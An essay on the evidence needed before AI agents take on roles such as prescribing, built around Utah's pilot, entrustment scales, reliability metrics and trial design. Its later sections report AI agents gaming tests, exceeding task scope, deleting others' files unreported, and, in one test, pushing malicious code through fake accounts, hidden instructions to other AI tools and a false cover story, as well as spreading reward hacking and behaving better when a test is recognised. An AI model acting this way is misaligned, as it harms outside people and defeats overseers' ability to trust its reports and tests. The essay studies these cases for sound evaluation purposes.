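# What evidence should admit AI agents to roles reserved for humans

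## Reserved roles, scope of practice and levels of autonomy

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that asks the patient a few questions and decides whether to renew. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design in which the company's physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals are sent, then check the next 1,000 after they are sent. After that, the system decides alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, so Utah agreed not to enforce some of its rules while the trial runs.

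A reserved role is one that law, licensing or an institution's own rules allow only qualified humans to perform. Prescribing and practising law are examples, as is driving in most places. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions rather than only giving answers, are starting to enter a few of these roles, usually in stages. Nurse practitioners, dental therapists, prescribing psychologists and legal technicians similarly sought authority that an older profession held, and their disputes produced a good deal of research on how to tell whether a newcomer is ready.

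### How law reserves a role

The most common way to reserve a role is to require a licence to practise. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved legal activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. Anyone who does any of these without authorisation or an exemption commits an offence. Most legal advice is not on the list, so people with no legal qualification may sell it, but they may not call themselves solicitors because a separate statute protects that title. Protecting a title helps the public identify who has qualified, but does not itself restrict who may do the work.

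Medicine also requires a signature. A pharmacist dispenses on the authority of a named prescriber, even in Utah's trial. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, a provider may be the "named prescriber" for renewals without dealing with the patient, and the state's licensing division will not discipline that provider for relying on the AI. Transport regulation has relied on human presence. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, though since 2022 an amendment has let an automated driving system satisfy the requirement if it complies with domestic rules. Signatures and presence guarantee less than they appear to, because a person can sign without reading or sit at the wheel without watching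 the road.

Utah's licensing division promised Doctronic that, for 12 months with one possible extension, it would take no action over conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. This is not a licence, and either the state's AI office or the company may end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) nevertheless quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, describing the step as "giving something that is not human a medical license". For the patient, that seems right. The legal form still matters for evidence, because a permission that the state can withdraw at any time can reasonably rest on less proof than a licence, which a board can normally revoke only after a hearing.

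Utah's medical licensing board called prescription refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" in a letter quoted in Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026). The board argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of dose, side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions. Doctronic's proposal, part of its agreement with the state, describes refills as largely routine, since clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient or by working through a standard set of questions. Both descriptions are probably true of some refills, but they call for different evidence. The company needs to show that its system follows the guideline if renewal is routine, but if renewal is a reassessment, it needs to show that the system detects what has changed since the last visit, which is much harder.

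Reserving a role for humans also settles who is accountable for a mistake. According to researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, the line of responsibility is short when a physician wrongly renews a medicine (a named clinician, a licence, a board, a malpractice insurer). An agent might make fewer errors than the physicians it replaces and still leave an injured patient unsure whom to pursue. Evidence of performance does not address this reason for keeping a role reserved.

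### Scope of practice and grades of supervision

Most licences limit what a practitioner may do, for whom, and under what supervision. These limits are called the scope of practice, and they change over time. Utah, for example, has in recent years extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, according to Doctronic's proposal.

The company's permission looks like a very narrow scope of practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the system renew a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a medicine on an agreed list if a licensed provider has already prescribed it to a Utah resident. The system may not start a new medicine, alter a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The Utah Code (2024) requires every agreement of this type to limit the scope of the AI's use.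 Beyond individual agreements, there is little guidance. Slides from the State of Utah on AI in medical practice describe scope, supervision and liability as unsettled, and list the lack of any framework for competency or oversight among the regulatory gaps.

Supervision differs mainly in when it happens. A human may approve each decision before it takes effect (prior review) or check all or a sample of decisions afterwards (retrospective review). In intermediate arrangements, a supervisor can veto a decision but need not approve it, or the practitioner calls for help only if a case looks difficult, while at the highest level of autonomy nobody checks the decisions.

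Utah's AI office has tried to put these grades into statute. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the office posted draft language on 24 November 2026 that sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before provider review but must follow a written, approved protocol. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review".

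Most of the work is in the word "meaningful". A licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft then names five things that do not qualify:

- spot checks on a sample;
- checks that come only once the patient already has the result;
- a look to see that the software worked or that the paperwork has no gaps;
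- a default under which the system's decision takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- review by a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of the case at hand.

By this standard, the second stage of Doctronic's pilot, in which physicians look at 1,000 renewals after the fact, involves no meaningful review. The last item on the list is the most demanding, because it makes the grade of supervision depend on the reviewer's working conditions as well as on the rule. A hospital could therefore change class just by giving its physicians longer queues.

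In the directive class, a written protocol can take the place of a supervisor because supervisors do a lot of their work in advance. In *Bridging the gap*, a study of how to define the work of first-year doctors, clinicians described letting a junior see a patient alone only after suggesting what to ask and what to look out for. A protocol provides the same kind of guidance with less flexibility.

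### Entrustment

By 2005, medical schools had drawn up long lists of competencies. *Bringing competencies closer to day-to-day clinical work through entrustable professional activities* recounts that critics found these lists cumbersome and saw a gap between them and physicians' daily work. That year Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, responded by proposing that medical educators organise training around what are now called entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* distinguishes EPAs, which describe pieces of work, from competencies, which describe a person's qualities. Entrustment is a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do one of these activities with less supervision. A trainee may be ready to close a wound alone but far from ready to run a resuscitation.

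The usual scale has five levels. At level 1 the trainee only watches. At level 2 the trainee acts while a supervisor is directly and actively involved, and at level 3 the supervisor comes when called and is quickly available. At level 4 supervision happens at a distance or after the event. At level 5 the trainee supervises more junior colleagues in the same task. Some programmes subdivide these levels. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* sets out a scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan that divides level 3 according to whether the supervisor checks every item, only the key items, or the key items only when it seems necessary.

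A full EPA description is closer to a contract than to a mark sheet. The one in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, written for occupational therapists, has eight parts, which include the limits of the task, the risks if it goes wrong, the sources of information behind the decision, and an expiry date. Teachers using it do not grade what they have just seen. They say how they would assign a similar task to this trainee next time, so each rating is a prediction. The expiry date would matter even more for software, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight and the earlier observations may then describe something that no longer exists. (Utah's draft would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they are running.)

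*Entrustment as Assessment* recommends basing high-stakes decisions on several sources of evidence, such as short observations at work, feedback from different colleagues, and tests of knowledge and skill. Its subtitle refers to recognising "the Ability, the Right, and the Duty to Act". An assessor can measure the ability, but someone with authority has to confer the right, so the article calls on regulators, insurers and patients to accept that a physician in training can bear full responsibility for specific tasks. Ten Cate and Taylor (2020) extend the idea beyond training and suggest that fully described EPAs could provide standards for certifying bodies and define the boundaries of scope of practice.

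Doctronic's permission was roughly task by task, which makes entrustment an attractive but imperfect model for AI agents. *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities* stresses that every such activity calls on several competencies at once. A supervisor who entrusts one task to a medical resident knows that the resident has been through medical school and will probably recognise a problem outside the task. A regulator cannot assume the same of an agent that has shown only that it can do the task.

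### Capability and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for agents that also has five levels. It defines autonomy as how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
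| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked and may suggest actions | Makes the plans and decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps with no means of taking over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies what is missing, approves or refuses |
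| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Their example shows that the level of autonomy is a choice by holding everything else fixed. A user asks the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts. The agent is equally capable in both cases, and only what it is permitted to do differs. A very capable agent can therefore operate at a low level, and a less capable one can operate at a high level if the task is simple and well bounded.

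Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day unsupervised. Limiting an agent's tools serves some of the same purpose as a nurse's or paralegal's scope of practice, and is often easier to enforce.

The same level number means different degrees of autonomy on the two scales, so a level on one cannot be carried over to the other. A level 4 trainee works at a distance from a supervisor who may only check afterwards, whereas a level 4 agent stops for approval before consequential actions, which is much closer to prior review.

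The agent scale is also hard to apply to reserved roles because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In Utah that is the patient, so the reviewing physician could be removed from the process without changing the user's involvement. The user can also be another AI, so an agent could be graded at the approver level with no human approving anything. For a reserved role, the grade has to describe the involvement of a qualified human, whoever made the request.

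*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does not keep capability and autonomy entirely separate. To find an agent's level, it proposes running the agent on benchmark tasks alone and then with increasing help from a user, until its success rate reaches a threshold *T*. The amount of help needed to reach *T* determines the level, and an agent that needs none is at level 5. This seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could have at a given success rate, rather than how much its designers have given it. That is still useful, particularly if an outside body is to certify the highest level at which an agent may run, as the essay also suggests. But the procedure does not specify how to choose *T*, and that choice is most of the problem for a pharmacist or a court.

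So an institution considering moving an agent up a level has to decide what evidence would justify the move and who should judge it. The second decision can be as contentious as the first. Perrone reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the Utah pilot, and that the head of the medical licensing board says its members learned of the programme from the news.

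Several kinds of evidence are available. Examiners can test a candidate's knowledge, reliability and conduct before practice. Researchers can run trials that compare newcomers with the people who do the job now. In a waiver pilot, a regulator suspends a rule for a limited time in exchange for monitoring and data. Where legislatures have widened a profession's scope, economists and health researchers can compare outcomes before and after the change, or between places that made it and places that did not. Once the work is under way, operating records and incident reports build up, and regulators can use statistical methods to calculate how many cases without harm they would need before drawing a conclusion. Researchers can also measure how often human supervisors catch the errors they are supposed to catch.

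## Tests before practice: knowledge, reliability and conduct

Professions examine candidates' knowledge before letting them practise, and many also inquire into their character. They seldom test whether a candidate performs consistently, because supervisors observe this over several years of training. An AI agent has not had those years of supervision, so tests have to establish more about it than about a person.

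### What an examination score predicts

A licensing examination is meant to keep out people who know too little to practise safely. A panel of practitioners usually sets the pass mark by estimating how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. Examiners then treat a few hundred answers as a sample of everything the candidate might need to know.

Doctors' examination scores partly predict how their patients fare. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care by international medical school graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied doctors who had trained abroad and were treating heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania. Each extra 20 points on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing examination, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower relative risk of death among their patients. In *Associations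 of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, Gray and colleagues (2024) studied newly trained hospital doctors caring for Medicare patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were about 8% less likely to die within a week than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency showed no significant association with deaths. This is awkward for entrustment, which relies on supervisors' judgement.

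Neither study can show that the pass mark is in the right place, because people who never pass do not treat patients. Both studies also compare only people who had been through medical school. Someone who can answer a question about heart failure has usually also examined patients with it. The examination works partly because this knowledge and experience usually occur together, but an AI system may have the knowledge without the experience.

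By 2025, leading models correctly answered more than 90% of the questions in MedQA, a standard set modelled on the US medical licensing examination, so a regulator could not use it to choose between them. More realistic tests still showed differences between models. OpenAI released one of these, HealthBench, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60%, and later models have scored higher.

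A model's medical knowledge may also fail to help the person using it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about 1,300 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the written scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would. A multiple-choice exam would not have revealed this problem. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting users to supply missing details.

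Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, concludes that passing a board-style examination is no longer a meaningful benchmark for AI. Licensing has always paired competency assessments with training requirements and continuing surveillance, so it never relied on the examination alone. Bressman wants regulators to measure confabulation (making things up), sycophancy, brittleness and unpredictable variation before deployment. An examination can still rule out systems that fail it, but a pass should only qualify a system for harder tests. One proposed framework would require an agent to match the median human score.

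### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This is the right measure when a successful attempt is easy to identify, as when a programmer runs ten candidate programs and keeps the one that works. It doesn't suit prescribing, because a patient gets only one prescription. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

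If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

At 95% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

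Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each of Doctronic's groups of medicines. An agent that is right 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting all 250 right.

In practice the tester does not know *p*. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that interpret satellite data after disasters, gives a standard way to estimate pass^k. The tester runs a task *n* times, counts the *c* successes, and calculates the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes, which is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, only nine of the 45 possible sets leave out the failure, so the estimate is 20%. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average. An estimate from one task is very rough with either method, so a benchmark averages over many tasks.

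An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time over 100 tasks. It might fail every task one time in twenty, which gives a pass^8 of 66%. Or it might always succeed on 95 tasks and always fail on the other five, which gives a pass^8 of 95%. An agent with the second pattern is much easier to admit to a reserved role, because a regulator who can identify the five tasks in advance can exclude them from its scope of practice, which isn't possible when failures are random.

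The same arithmetic applies within one long job. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 95% of the time will finish correctly about two times in three, unless something catches its mistakes. Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed twelve published benchmarks for agents that work with maps and satellite data. On one of them, the best agent fell short of an expert's sequence of steps by 7 percentage points on jobs needing two or three tool calls, and by 56 points on jobs needing eleven or more. Finishing a job was also a poor sign of having done it properly. One framework had a reported success rate of 79.7%, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. Many of the models in these benchmarks are now old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. But only one of the twelve benchmarks repeated its runs, and testing newer models would not fix that.

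### Declining a task

Regulators license clinicians on the assumption that they will refer a patient elsewhere when a case is beyond them. Testers can check for this in an agent by including tasks that nobody could complete with the information supplied, and counting how often the agent declines them. In satellite work, for example, cloud might cover the flooded area, or no satellite might have passed over since the earthquake. In prescribing, the equivalent might be a request to renew a prescription for a patient whose record lacks a necessary blood result.

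Angelidis and colleagues found such tasks in three of the twelve benchmarks. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model on solvable tasks but the worst at rejecting unsolvable ones. It rejected 17% of them, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Across the three benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and correct refusal ranged from −0.25 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. With only eight to eleven models in each comparison, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The result is a good reason to test refusal separately, but it does not prove that accuracy and refusal are unrelated.

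Telling an agent to check its own work does not seem to solve the problem. On another of the benchmarks, two rounds of self-criticism raised the share of all questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly from 40% to 64.5%, but this was because it answered more questions. Its precision on the questions it chose to answer went from 72% to 71%.

An agent could also score perfectly on impossible tasks by declining everything. To prevent this, testers can plot the agent's error rate on the tasks it accepts against the share it accepts, at different confidence levels. An institution might then see that an agent can handle 70% of requests with 1% errors, or 95% with 4%, and send the rest to a clinician. Angelidis and colleagues argue that a crisis service loses minutes when an agent declines, but people can die when it confidently produces a wrong map. A clinic with no clinician free to take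 the declined requests would weigh delay against error differently.

Their entry test for agents would repeat each task five times, add unanswerable variants, and require a stable pass^k and a minimum rate of sensible refusal. They leave that minimum for whoever will use the agent to set, much as Feng and colleagues left the threshold *T* open in their scale of autonomy. No published satellite benchmark reports both measures, so no agent has formally passed.

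### Character screening in medicine and law

An able and reliable practitioner may still be dishonest. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis et al., 2005) compared 235 doctors disciplined by state medical boards with 469 undisciplined graduates of the same schools. Student files recorded unprofessional behaviour for 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, doctors with such records had about three times the odds of later discipline. Severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic, was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 8.5. A severely diminished capacity for self-improvement, which included failing to accept criticism, had an odds ratio of 3.1. Low admission test scores and poor early grades also predicted discipline, but explained less of it.

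Bar authorities in the United States rely more on what applicants disclose about themselves, including convictions, debts and academic misconduct. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, compared the application files of about 1,300 Connecticut lawyers with their later disciplinary records. Some answers were statistically associated with discipline, but most applicants with warning signs were never disciplined, and the researchers concluded that the inquiry was of little use for predicting who would be.

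These findings are more compatible than they look, because discipline is rare. Suppose 25 in every 1,000 practitioners without a warning sign later face discipline, and the sign triples the odds. Then about 71 in every 1,000 practitioners with the sign will face discipline, and a board that rejected them all would exclude about 13 people who would never have been disciplined for each one who would. It would also miss most of the people who are later disciplined, since 61% of the disciplined doctors in Papadakis and colleagues' study had no such warning sign on file. The source of the information probably matters too. Teachers had watched the medical students for years, while the bar applicants were describing themselves when they had a strong incentive to look good.

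### Cheating rates

Examiners can easily put an AI agent through a hundred staged temptations, which they cannot do with a bar applicant, and several organisations now run such tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

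The table combines Gray Swan's published rates with rates for four more models reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
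| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's reputation is a poor substitute for testing the particular model. An institution would also need to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

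Deleting a file is much less serious than harming a patient, but the headline of Cawley (2026) gives a reason to care about it: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The reasoning resembles that of Papadakis and colleagues, who found that missed clinics in medical school predicted discipline decades later in some careers. The idea has some direct support in AI from Anthropic research from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Nobody has yet published the equivalent of the medical study, which would follow agents with different cheating rates into real work and compare the harm they did.

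The rates also depend on the tasks and on how testers look for cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which a model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the findings, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time when questioned afterwards, so testers could not rely on asking them.

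Cheating also distorts tests of ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. Instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. An agent's pass rate may therefore reflect both skill and cheating, and a regulator has to read the transcripts to separate them.

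### Claude Mythos 5 and the July 2026 test

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the agent submitted a malicious change to a real open-source software project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The Record reports that when a user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed to have included the code by accident. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

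Most of the 122 runs AISI reviewed went as intended, but ten contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs and acknowledges that they affected real people and organisations. It also says that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and that AISI did not yet know when the agent understood its actions were real.

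To find out how much that mattered, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's work so far into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack and edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 mostly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

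This gap between answers and actions is the investigation's most useful finding for anyone designing a character test for agents. Mythos 5 would have passed an interview, much as most lawyers who are later struck off pass a questionnaire. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a clue, though a human who uses such assistants would also have one. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured letting the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think a drive to complete the task probably causes it, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training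 process. A plausible excuse may also mislead a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic judged that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

The researchers then built 100 simulated exercises with different details. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. If an agent refrains only because it expects to fail, a more capable successor may not refrain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes tests before that model's release, did find a higher rate in GPT-6 Astra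 than in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The tests so far examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructions not to write code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated.

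Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating considerably, but less so when the record contained an accepted cheat.

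The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other research found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem, many of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. We do not yet know whether an agent that renews prescriptions would pick up bad habits from a patient's chart. But a hospital agent would regularly read other people's accepted work, so a conduct test that supplies an empty record omits an important condition of the job.

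### When a model recognises the test

People also behave better under observation. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, found that 7.0% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, against 7.2% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. An examiner can assume that a human candidate on best behaviour still resembles the same person at work, but a model might behave quite differently when it recognises a test.

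Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those. If testers observe misbehaviour at an overall rate *r*, the rate in the runs it did not recognise is *r* / (1 − *a*). An observed rate of 1% with recognition in 90% of runs would then imply a rate of 10% when the model believes its work is real. If it recognises every run, an observed rate of zero gives no information about its behaviour outside tests. Real models are unlikely to behave so consistently, but the calculation illustrates how far a good score could mislead.

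AISI encountered this problem with the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs. Later Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often, and they rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether training had made the models behave better or made them better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. On the published figures, the bad result for Mythos 5 is stronger evidence than the good results for its successors.

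Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed that no real person was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting the bad behaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems right for a reserved role, because an agent that treats a suspected test as permission to misbehave will eventually mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it persuaded itself that a real maintainer was simulated.

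The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult. AISI has tested Anthropic models in a simulation of research work inside an AI laboratory, which the models could not reliably tell from real use. But small clues can give a test away. When AISI placed an open-source agent in a closed environment in 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning them in training but does not make a test look like ordinary work.

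Testers can also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and publish that alongside the score. They can either read the model's reasoning or ask it afterwards what the exercise was for, and the two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a more direct approach, in which researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test. In some cases misbehaviour then increased, which suggests that recognition had been reducing it.

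Testing agents on real cases avoids much of the difficulty. Angelidis and colleagues propose replaying archived emergencies, giving the agent only the images available at the time, and comparing its maps with those that analysts delivered. The agent would then work on live events, with its output withheld. A pharmacy could do the same with old and then current renewal requests. This method suits work that ends in a single decision. It would be less informative about an agent that sends messages or negotiates, because the people in archived cases can't reply to it.

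Some behaviour may appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before deploying agents built on Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged afterwards, during monitored internal use, partly because long-running work across networks is hard to reproduce in a day. The institute argues for keeping tests before deployment but putting more weight on staged release, live monitoring and authorisation that must be renewed.

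## Trials that compare newcomers with the people who do the job now

In a trial, researchers assign similar patients to the newcomer or to the current practitioner and compare the outcomes. This can show whether patients are worse off when the newcomer does the work, which no test before practice can establish. The newcomer rarely needs to be better, since the case for admitting one usually rests on cost, speed or a shortage of doctors. The most suitable design is therefore often a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the newcomer is worse by more than a stated amount.

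### How the margin decides the verdict

The designers first choose a comparator, normally whatever care patients would otherwise get, and an outcome to count, such as deaths or missed cancers. They then set the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the current practitioner that they will accept. They have to set it before seeing any data, because afterwards it is easy to find a margin that gives the desired answer. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The newcomer passes if even the worst end of that interval is within the margin.

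Suppose 10% of patients have a bad outcome within a year when doctors renew their prescriptions, and 11% do when an agent renews them. Whether the agent passes the trial depends on the number of patients and on the margin, which is how much worse than the doctors' results the agent's results are allowed to be.

| Patients per group | 95% confidence interval for extra bad outcomes | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
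|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.5 to 9.5 points | Fails | Fails |
| 1,000 | −1.7 to 3.7 points | Passes | Fails |
| 4,000 | −0.3 to 2.3 points | Passes | Passes |

With 1,000 patients per group, the agent passes under one margin and fails under the other, on the same results. The choice of margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, not a statistical one. A margin of 5 points here would allow bad outcomes to rise from 10% to nearly 15%.

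Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence than ruling out a difference of a stated size, but the two are often confused. In the top row, a trial with 100 patients per group would find "no significant difference" between doctors and the agent, yet its results would be compatible with almost twice as many bad outcomes with the agent.

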